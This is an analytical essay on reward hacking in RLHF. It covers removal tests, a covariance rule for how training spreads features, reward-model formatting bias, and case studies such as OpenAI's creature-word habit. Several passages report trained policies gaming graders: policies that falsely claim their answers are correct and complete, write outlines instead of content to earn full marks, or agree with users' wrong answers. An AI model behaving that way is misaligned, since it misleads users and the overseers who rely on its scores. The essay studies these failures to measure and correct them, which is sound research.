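The second term becomes very large as G shrinks. The third arises because D and G both use the trained policy's scores, so their errors are correlated. A researcher should therefore resample the prompts and recalculate the ratio each time, rather than combine separate intervals for D and G. If some of the resampled gains fall near or below zero, the percentage isn't worth reporting.

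Medical researchers often report the percentage anyway. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* found it in over a third of the studies it reviewed. Of these, 21 had fewer than 500 participants, although an earlier simulation had found the percentage unstable in samples of that size. The review also notes that a trivial indirect effect can make up a large share of the total effect if the total is trivial too. In such cases, it recommends reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval and leaving out the percentage.

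In the rent-seeking paper, a difference was more useful than a ratio. Wang and colleagues asked whether a policy gains more unsupported reward from a proxy built on the same base model, and whether reinforcement learning strengthens this advantage. The advantage, measured in the capture index, was 0.002 with reinforcement learning (interval −0.100 to 0.101) and −0.030 with best-of-n selection (−0.052 to −0.008). They had planned to report the ratio of the two, which was −0.08, but declined to interpret it because the reinforcement-learning interval extends so far on both sides of zero. The difference was 0.032 (−0.072 to 0.131), so they could conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't strengthen the advantage by more than about 0.13.

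A removal test on several features should give the drop in points for each deletion and for the joint deletion, each with an interval. The interaction needs its own interval, calculated from the same responses. Percentages can go beside these figures when the gain is clearly above zero and the parts all have the same sign.

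## Does the test predict what training will do?

A removal test measures how much the headers in a finished response add to its reward-model score. Showing that training made the policy write more headers because the reward model rewards them requires different evidence. A policy can learn to write more headers even if deleting them doesn't lower the score, or fewer even if each one raises it.

### How a feature can spread without being rewarded

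Reinforcement learning makes whole responses more or less probable. Headers become more common if the responses that contain them outscore other responses to the same prompt, whatever the reason for the higher scores. Wang and colleagues start from this idea in their forecasting paper. Suppose that a small training update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The mean level of a feature m then changes by approximately

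change in mean m ≈ η × Cov(m, r)

Cov(m, r), the covariance of the feature m and the reward r over the policy's responses to one prompt, is the average product of their deviations from their means. Evolutionary biologists use the same formula for the effect of selection on a trait.

In this invented example, a reward model gives one point per 100 words and nothing for headers. The policy writes each of four responses a quarter of the time:

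| Words | Headers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 | 2 | 3 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 |

Removing the header markup leaves the words and the score unchanged, so the test measures zero effect of headers on the score. But the number of headers and the score have a covariance of 1.5, because the long answers score higher and have more headers. One update with step size η = 0.1 therefore raises the mean number of headers from 2 to about 2.15.

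The opposite can happen too. Suppose the reward model also gives half a point per header, and the policy puts four headers on its shortest answer, two on each of the middle ones and none on the longest. Deleting all headers would lower the mean score by one point, but the covariance is −0.5, so the first update makes headers rarer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same rule independently. For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance is

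p(1 − p) × (mean score with the feature − mean score without it)

where p is the share of responses that have the feature. The direction of the first change therefore depends on a plain difference in means between responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that a removal test tries to improve on. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for anything the policy almost never writes, such as triple spaces between words.

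Under stronger optimization, a few responses with very high scores can outweigh the difference in mean scores and reverse the direction of change. Shapira and colleagues tested whether the difference in means predicts that direction, using questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models scored responses that agreed with the user higher on average than responses that corrected the user. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as predicted.

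In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) describe an experiment similar to the example with headers. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, on certain prompts, its answers containing the word "AI" were better than its answers without it. Given pairs of answers with similar content, four public reward models unconnected with this policy all tended to prefer the one without the word, so a good removal test would probably have found that the word lowered the reward. But in best-of-n selection, all four picked answers with "AI" more often as n increased.

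One of these reward models, SARM, also selected answers from two ordinary policies whose use of the word "AI" had no link to quality. As n rose from 4 to 16, the share of selected answers with the word fell from 15.6% to 13.4% for one policy and from 17.6% to 14.8% for the other. So the direction of the change depended on which of a policy's answers contained the word.

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, describes a possible counterexample, in which a policy apparently didn't learn a cue that went with the reward. In a large set of multiple-choice questions, the correct option came from a real document and a language model had written the wrong ones, so a policy could have learned to recognize human writing instead of solving the problems. Xin trained one policy on the original questions and another on a version with every option reworded, then measured how much accuracy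 fell when one wrong option appeared in its original wording. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the first policy and 2.7 for the second, so training on the original questions didn't increase reliance on the cue.

This is weak evidence against the covariance rule. The cue was faint, since a classifier using five surface statistics scored only 0.562, where 0.5 is chance. Each policy had a single run of 60 steps, and accuracy across the tests ranged from 19% to 30% on four-option questions. We can't infer much about which shortcuts a policy would eventually take when it has barely learned the task. The cue is also a property of the questions, not of the policy's own writing.

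### Changing the rewards and forecasting the result

To show that a reward for headers makes a policy write more of them, a researcher has to change the reward and train again. Wang and colleagues did this on a large scale in the forecasting paper, and they calculated the expected effect of each change in advance.

For an edit to a reward model, let Δr be a response's new score minus its old score. Their forecast is

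change in mean m ≈ κ × E[Cov(m, Δr)]

This is the change relative to continued training with the old reward model. E averages over prompts, and κ is how far training moves the policy. Computing the covariance requires only samples from the current policy and scores from both reward models, with no training. Wang and colleagues used 16 responses to each of 200 prompts.

They compared this with a forecast based on deleting features. It takes the change in each feature's reward per unit, as measured by deletion, and multiplies it by the covariances among the features. If the reward for headers rises and headers tend to occur with lists, this method predicts more lists too. It only includes rewards for features that an editor can delete. The two forecasts agree if the edit changes the reward by a fixed amount per unit of each of these features and changes nothing else.

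To deliberately change how much the reward model rewards a feature, the researchers added pairs to its training data, each consisting of a response and a copy with that feature deleted. They labeled each pair with the probability that the original should win. If the old reward model scored the two versions equally, the placebo's label is 50%, which keeps the old preference. Adding 4 points to the intended score gap raises the label to 98%, and subtracting 4 lowers it to 2%.

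The edits covered four features: headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. Each feature had a high and a low setting, which gives 16 combinations. Wang and colleagues used a fractional factorial design, choosing eight combinations so that each feature was high in four and low in four. This let them estimate each feature's effect even though all four varied at once. They trained each of six parent policies for 200 steps against each of the eight edited reward models and the placebo, for a total of 54 runs.

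Under two of the eight edits, responses grew so long that 48% and 30% of them reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. The main analysis excludes these two edits under a rule set in advance. Compared with the placebo, policies used headers and bold type more under all four remaining edits that raised the reward for them, by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations, and less under both edits that lowered it. The use of list markers also changed in the intended direction under all six. In this testbed, then, rewarding a formatting feature causes a policy to use it more.

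The size of the changes was harder to predict. The next table gives the explained share, which is one minus the ratio of squared forecast errors to squared changes. Both methods use one fitted κ per feature.

| Feature | Explained by covariance | Explained by deletion prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold type | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

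The reward change from deleting a feature was a better guide than the covariance for headers and bold type. For the four features that can be deleted, each method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose forecast had the same sign for every parent policy. Length accounts for almost all of the difference between 82% and 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that when they raised the reward for headers, the longer responses that carried headers also gained reward. Deleting the headers from such a response doesn't reveal the extra reward for its length.

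A removal test can recover much of what it misses if it also includes the deletion of an ordinary sentence. Adding the change in the value of a random sentence to the analysis raised the share explained by deletion effects from 50% to 73%, while the share explained by the covariance stayed at 82%. Leaving out the two runaway edits didn't favour the covariance, since with all eight edits it explained 83% and deletion effects explained 15%.

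Planted changes favour the deletion estimates, because the researchers built those changes out of deletions. Developers more often replace a reward model with a better one. Wang and colleagues tried three such replacements, again fixing their forecasts in advance. With κ taken from the planted edits, the covariance explained 66% of the changes. With κ fitted to the new runs, it explained 77%, compared with 30% for the deletion estimates. The largest error came with a Llama reward model, where the policy added about three and a half times as many headers as predicted.

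### A forecast that expires

With rent in place of m, the same formula predicts whether an edit will widen the gap between proxy and gold reward. Here are the six edits in the order of the forecast, from the largest predicted rise in rent to the largest predicted fall. The changes are in standard deviations, relative to the placebo:

| Reward for headers and bold | Reward for list markers | Change in rent, steps 20–30 | Change in rent, steps 160–200 |
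|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Lowered | +0.023 | +0.070 |
| Raised | Lowered | +0.024 | +0.100 |
| Raised | Raised | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Raised | Raised | −0.006 | +0.160 |
| Lowered | Lowered | −0.008 | +0.106 |
| Lowered | Raised | −0.029 | +0.232 |

(Edits that look alike in the table differ in their rewards for summaries and resource lists.)

Early in training, the forecast puts only one neighbouring pair of edits in the wrong order, a rank correlation of 0.94. By the end, the correlation is −0.77. The edit that reduced rent most early on then shows the largest increase in rent, so a developer who tested these edits with 30-step runs would have picked the worst one.

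The reversal appeared again in a second batch with equalized reward scales and in a third with a different training algorithm, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of runs. The cause is less clear. The original proxy's scores barely moved, so almost all of the late rise in rent comes from a fall in gold reward. The changes in formatting, summaries, resource lists and length, valued at their estimated rent before the edit, would have barely changed rent (−0.011), but it rose by 0.118 on average. The policies must therefore have changed in some other way that was not measured.

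The policies had also moved furthest from their starting point after edits that cut the reward for headers. In a follow-up with cuts and increases of equal size, policies again moved further after a cut, but gold reward did not consistently fall as the distance grew. After 400 steps, the covariance between formatting and the cut had doubled under a strong drift penalty and changed sign under a weaker one. A forecast made at the start of training can therefore become outdated, so Wang and colleagues recommend recalculating the covariance at a checkpoint.

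The three replacement reward models kept their predicted order to the end of training. None lowered the reward for headers, so they don't show whether a more natural way of lowering it would be safe. All these results come from one policy family with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for 200 to 400 steps. Much larger policies can write in more ways that score well, and nobody has shown how long a forecast stays accurate for them.

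### What happens when a feature stops being rewarded

A developer who finds a high price for some feature will probably want to remove the reward for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that such corrections often shift the problem to another feature. The covariance formula suggests how. A length penalty subtracts λ points per 100 tokens, so Δr = −λ × length / 100. For any other feature m, the forecast becomes

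change in mean m ≈ −κ × (λ / 100) × E[Cov(m, length)]

If a policy's shorter answers express doubt less often, a length penalty will make the policy sound more confident, even though the reward model scores confidence the same way as before.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama policy with no penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, using four random seeds for each:

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
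|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct on TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty had the intended effect on length, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But the policy's answers to factual questions expressed more confidence and were wrong more often. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

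Lamparth and colleagues' conclusion that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence is less certain. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points (with a wide interval, from 29% to 52% correct under the strong penalty). A length penalty could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to confidence. The researchers didn't measure whether the reward model favours confident wording in this policy's answers. A removal test could measure this by deleting expressions of doubt from the answers and rescoring them, although some of those expressions would be warranted.

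In the rent-seeking paper, Wang and colleagues also found that judges rated answers from a policy trained with a length penalty below those from a policy trained with no correction.

Another way to remove a length bias is to fit a curve of score against length and subtract it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction of this kind on five reward models. Over all responses to a set of instructions, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a nearly complete success. They then used the corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 responses to each instruction. These are the results for the four current reward models (the fifth is an older one):

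| Reward model | Correlation with length within a prompt, before | After | Win rate against uncorrected selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

After the correction, scores depended more strongly on length for three of the four, and all four now favoured shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) attributes this to best-of-n comparing only responses to the same prompt. A correlation over all responses also includes differences between prompts, so removing it can correct too much or too little within a prompt.

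The correction had mixed effects on the quality of the selected answers. The win rate fell below 50% for only two of the four reward models, by less than two points, and it rose for the model with the strongest remaining dependence on length. On mathematics problems, accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 67.9% with the Allen AI model and changed by less than one point with the other three.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. Their proof uses a proxy reward a + b + q, where q is true quality and a and b are unwanted features. The correction removes a, which changes b in the trained policy by −Cov(a, b)/β and q by −Cov(a, q)/β, where β is the strength of the drift penalty. The covariances are computed over the starting policy's responses, so two starting policies can give opposite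 outcomes even when every result on the test set is identical.

Measuring how much reward the model adds for a has the same limitation, because it doesn't show which other features accompany a in a particular policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend running best-of-n or a short training run with the corrected reward model, then measuring quality and several untargeted features in the outputs. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed reported all of this. A short training run may still not be long enough, given the late reversal in the forecasting paper.

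### The creature words in ChatGPT

A case from a deployed product shows how the two kinds of evidence would fit together. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explained why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

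OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with its own reward signal. To find out whether that signal was responsible for the creature words, the company compared training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward was higher on average for the outputs with creature words.

This is a difference in means within a task, so by Shapira and colleagues' formula it is the right comparison for predicting whether training will make the words more common. It doesn't show that the reward signal favoured the words themselves, because OpenAI was rewarding playful language and the outputs with goblins may have been more playful. OpenAI's claim that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures" is plausible, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

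A removal test would have helped decide between these explanations. An editor could replace "a little goblin in your code" with "a little fault in your code", leave the rest of the answer unchanged, and score it again with the Nerdy reward. A second edit could replace the goblin with an equally playful image that has no creature in it. If only the first edit lowered the score, the signal probably rewarded playfulness in general. If both edits lowered it by a similar amount, the signal probably rewarded mentions of creatures.

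Filtering two words out of the training data would do little if the reward favoured whimsical metaphors in general, because the policy could switch to other images. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the overused words, which suggests that the rewarded pattern was broader than goblins. The company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even without the Nerdy personality.

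Neither a removal test nor the covariance would have predicted how far the habit spread. The Nerdy reward applied only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, yet during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses to prompts without those instructions. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change where the reward doesn't apply. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit it learns on some prompts can appear on others. OpenAI also suspects a feedback loop, because developers reuse model outputs as training examples. It found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI detected the spread by counting the words in responses to both kinds of prompt during training.

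## Is the part of a gain that flows through style unearned?

A mediated share of 40% for formatting means that 40% of the reward gain passes through formatting, under whichever definition the researcher chose. Formatting can make an answer better, so that 40% isn't necessarily unearned. In the kettle example, the formatted answer scored 0.8 points more than the plain one. Someone standing at the sink may well find the formatted answer easier to follow, and if so, part of the 0.8 rewards a better answer.

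In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the biased part of a judge's score while true quality stays level or falls. A removal test with one reward model can't detect this, because the drop in score combines any loss of quality with any loss of undeserved credit.

### Distraction or part of quality

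In their forecasting paper, Wang and colleagues list length and formatting among the features that "have no value for a careful reader". A weaker claim is enough to make the case against style. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, accept that people may genuinely prefer some formats. They worry that a policy can add bold type much more easily than improve its content. When training repeatedly rewards the policy's own outputs, even a mild preference for bold type can therefore grow into heavy use of it. They add that developers want to satisfy users in general but learn what users want from a small group of labellers.

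Lambert defends the opposite view, that "style is intertwined with what the information is". He points out that a retelling of familiar material, such as the book *Sapiens*, can become a bestseller. He also shows two answers explaining RLHF, from versions of Tulu 3 before and after preference training. They contain similar information, but the second arranges much of it in numbered points with bold labels. He argues that training would still be worth something to users if it only made models more fun to use. But he doesn't defend all formatting. He describes small models trained to be chatty that beat GPT-4 on automatic leaderboards but found few users.

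These views conflict less than they seem to. Lambert argues that style can have value, and Zhang and colleagues describe how strong optimization affects it. Two headers may help a reader find the right part of an answer and ten more may get in the way, but a reward model adds points for all twelve. The useful question is how much of the reward for a given amount of formatting corresponds to a benefit.

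### What people and models prefer

Zhang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in several datasets. The next table shows the share of answers with each pattern in about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and about 170,000 GPT-4 judgements from AlpacaEval:

| Pattern | Preferred by people | Rejected by people | Preferred by GPT-4 | Rejected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
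| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 share most of these preferences and that GPT-4's are usually stronger. That fits the results for bold type and lists, but the gap for exclamation marks is larger in the human votes. People and GPT-4 also judged different answers, and the preferred answers were longer in both datasets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any pattern.

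The researchers therefore ran a removal test too. For each pattern, they took 200 responses, deleted the pattern and had seven scorers compare the two versions. These are the percentages of comparisons that the version with the pattern won, with ties counted as half:

| Scorer | Bold type | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
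| Pairwise model (Llama 3) | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Six of the seven scorers favoured bold type, but they differed on emoji. OffsetBias, NCSOFT's corrected version of FsfairX, favours lists more than FsfairX does.

Zhang and colleagues say that an unbiased scorer would choose each version about half the time, which assumes that the pattern has no value. If bold type made every answer slightly easier to read, a perfect scorer would choose the bold version every time. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of a preference, so ArmoRM's 98% could come from tiny differences in score.

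Another of their experiments is better evidence that a reward model's preference can be out of proportion to any benefit. They removed every example with bold type or lists from the training data, and the resulting reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. After they added pairs in which the version with a list was always labelled as better, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the model chose the list 77.5% of the time, although lists were no more useful to readers than before.

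Human judgements of edited pairs show that people want some structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority vote with the choices of reward models. The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, yet they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained a reward model to disfavour each feature. Its disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, but for structure it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The original model therefore had little bias towards structure to correct, judged by human preference.

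The value of formatting also depends on the task. In the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, answers with more bold type tended to win in most kinds of task, but the other formatting features showed no consistent pattern across tasks.

### Why a preference doesn't show that the format helps

People usually vote after reading two answers, without having to use either. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such votes identify the more helpful text. They gave 126 people mathematics and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans for solving it. Participants chose the plan they expected to help more, then worked through one of the two, picked at random. The researchers measured how often people reached the right answer on the first try and how long they took, adjusting for differences in skill.

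Participants voted for the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models did no better. Individual differences in taste don't explain this, because people were about as successful with plans they had voted against as with plans they had voted for. Brevity and similarity to the question predicted which plan people preferred, but not which plan helped.

This is good evidence against treating a vote as a measure of usefulness. It doesn't show that formatting is useless, because the interface presented every plan one step at a time, in the same layout.

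### Deleting the feature under two scorers

A researcher can get closer to the value of a feature by scoring the original and the edited text with both the proxy and the gold reward. This takes four numbers, invented here and all on a common scale:

| Scorer | Answer with headers | Headers deleted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Gold reward | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Headers add 0.4 points to the proxy reward but only 0.1 to the gold reward, so 0.3 points are unsupported by the gold reward. Deleting the headers lowers the total unsupported reward from 0.5 to 0.2. If the whole reward gain was 1.0, headers account for 40% of it, but only 30% of it is both due to headers and unsupported.

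In the forecasting paper, deleting all formatting lowered the proxy reward by 0.485 and the gold reward by 0.216, so by this measure about 45% of what formatting added to the proxy reward was earned. The gold reward fell by more than the proxy reward for headers and bold type alone, and also for closing summaries in most pairings of the rent-seeking paper. A developer who saw only the drop in proxy reward might penalize headers, which would make the answers worse by the gold reward. Style-controlled win rates carry a similar risk, because they subtract the benefits of formatting along with its undeserved credit.

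An average can also hide opposite effects. A gold drop of 0.1 could mean that headers add 0.5 points on requests for instructions and subtract 0.3 on an equal number of simple questions. The policy should then use headers only for the requests for instructions, but the average doesn't show this.

The comparison also depends on the common scale. Dividing each scorer's results by its own standard deviation gives them equal spread, but a point of proxy reward may still represent less quality than a point of gold reward. If irrelevant features produce much of the proxy's spread, dividing by that spread makes every proxy drop look smaller, including the one for headers.

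### When the gold evaluator has the same bias

Removing the headers and bold type lowers the gold reward, so either formatting has some value for a careful reader or the gold reward is biased too. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that one of the two gold reward models favours bold type, but that alone doesn't show how much of the preference is unjustified.

The paper on rubric-based reinforcement learning contains a simple model that helps here. Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as

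score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term is the joint effect of all the judge's biases. Let V be the true value of the headers, and let B_proxy and B_gold be the undeserved credit that each scorer gives them. Averaged over many responses, deleting the headers lowers the proxy reward by V + B_proxy and the gold reward by V + B_gold. The difference between the two drops is B_proxy − B_gold, so any bias that the scorers share cancels out. The drops of 0.4 and 0.1 are compatible with all of these cases:

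| Bias in the gold reward | True value of the headers | Undeserved part of the proxy drop |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The figure of 0.3 is correct only if the gold reward is unbiased about headers. If it also overrates them, 0.3 is too low.

In the model, bias is assumed to add to quality without interacting with it. This would be wrong for a judge that overlooks mistakes in tidy answers, because the undeserved credit for headers would then depend on how many mistakes there were. The bias term also depends only on the response, so a list gets the same undeserved credit whether or not the user asked for one. The planted bonus in the experiments is additive by design. The researchers use the ordinary judge's score without the bonus as a reference for quality, though they describe true quality as unobservable. That judge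 may have biases too.

Evaluators from other model families offer one check on the gold reward. In the rent-seeking paper, Wang and colleagues compared it with two Gemma judges and with Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude agreed with the gold reward on 87% of the pairs it decided, or about 79% if undecided pairs count as half agreement. But the two responses in a pair differ in many ways, so evaluators can agree on most pairs and still all overrate headers. Giving each evaluator the same answers with and without headers would be more informative. Even then, agreement could come from similar training data, since GPT-4 and several Llama-based scorers all favour bold type.

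Human raters are less likely to make the same errors as a reward model, and the results for vagueness and jargon show that their ratings can expose such errors. But raters can still favor an answer because it looks helpful, a problem that measuring task outcomes avoids. In the kettle example, a researcher could give the formatted instructions to half of the participants and the plain ones to the other half, then count how many people in each group rinse the kettle twice.

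But outcomes don't cover everything people value. If both groups did equally well but people enjoyed the formatted version more, Lambert would count their enjoyment as a benefit. Whether a reward for that enjoyment is earned depends on what the developer wants the assistant to provide.

### Regrading the same text

A developer can also leave the text alone and tell the grader what not to reward. Wang and colleagues did this in *OPD Before RL* with the policy that had learned to claim that its answers were correct and complete. Regrading with the stricter instructions lowered the mean score from 0.83 to 0.42. They then withdrew credit where the judge's supporting quotation was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer, and the mean fell to 0.40.

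About half of the original score therefore depended on lenient grading. This is stronger evidence of undeserved reward than a drop after deleting headers, because a response that only claims to have derived a formula doesn't deserve credit for deriving it. The leniency also weakened the training signal. On 41% of prompts, all eight of the policy's responses had received full marks, so the rubric score couldn't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

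Regrading also works when deleting the feature would remove most of the response. In another run, the policy learned to write outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote mostly instructions, such as "provide a quantitative example", and received full marks. When the judge had to find the requested content, the mean score in this run fell from 0.677 to 0.362.

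But regrading is not a mediation estimate. If r is the original grader and r′ the stricter one, the two methods measure

- removal: r(c₁, m₁) − r(c₁, 0)
- regrading: r(c₁, m₁) − r′(c₁, m₁)

They agree only if the stricter grader gives the full text the same score that the original grader would give the text without the claims. The researchers didn't score that shorter text, and the stricter grader may have lowered scores for other reasons too. The fall also isn't a share of the gain from training, because the researchers didn't regrade the starting policy's responses.

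The new instructions also contain a judgement about which kinds of style deserve credit. For their final comparison of training methods, the researchers used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, and told it not to penalize headings, summaries or wordy organization. A developer who considers headings a distraction would write different instructions and could get a different score for the same text.
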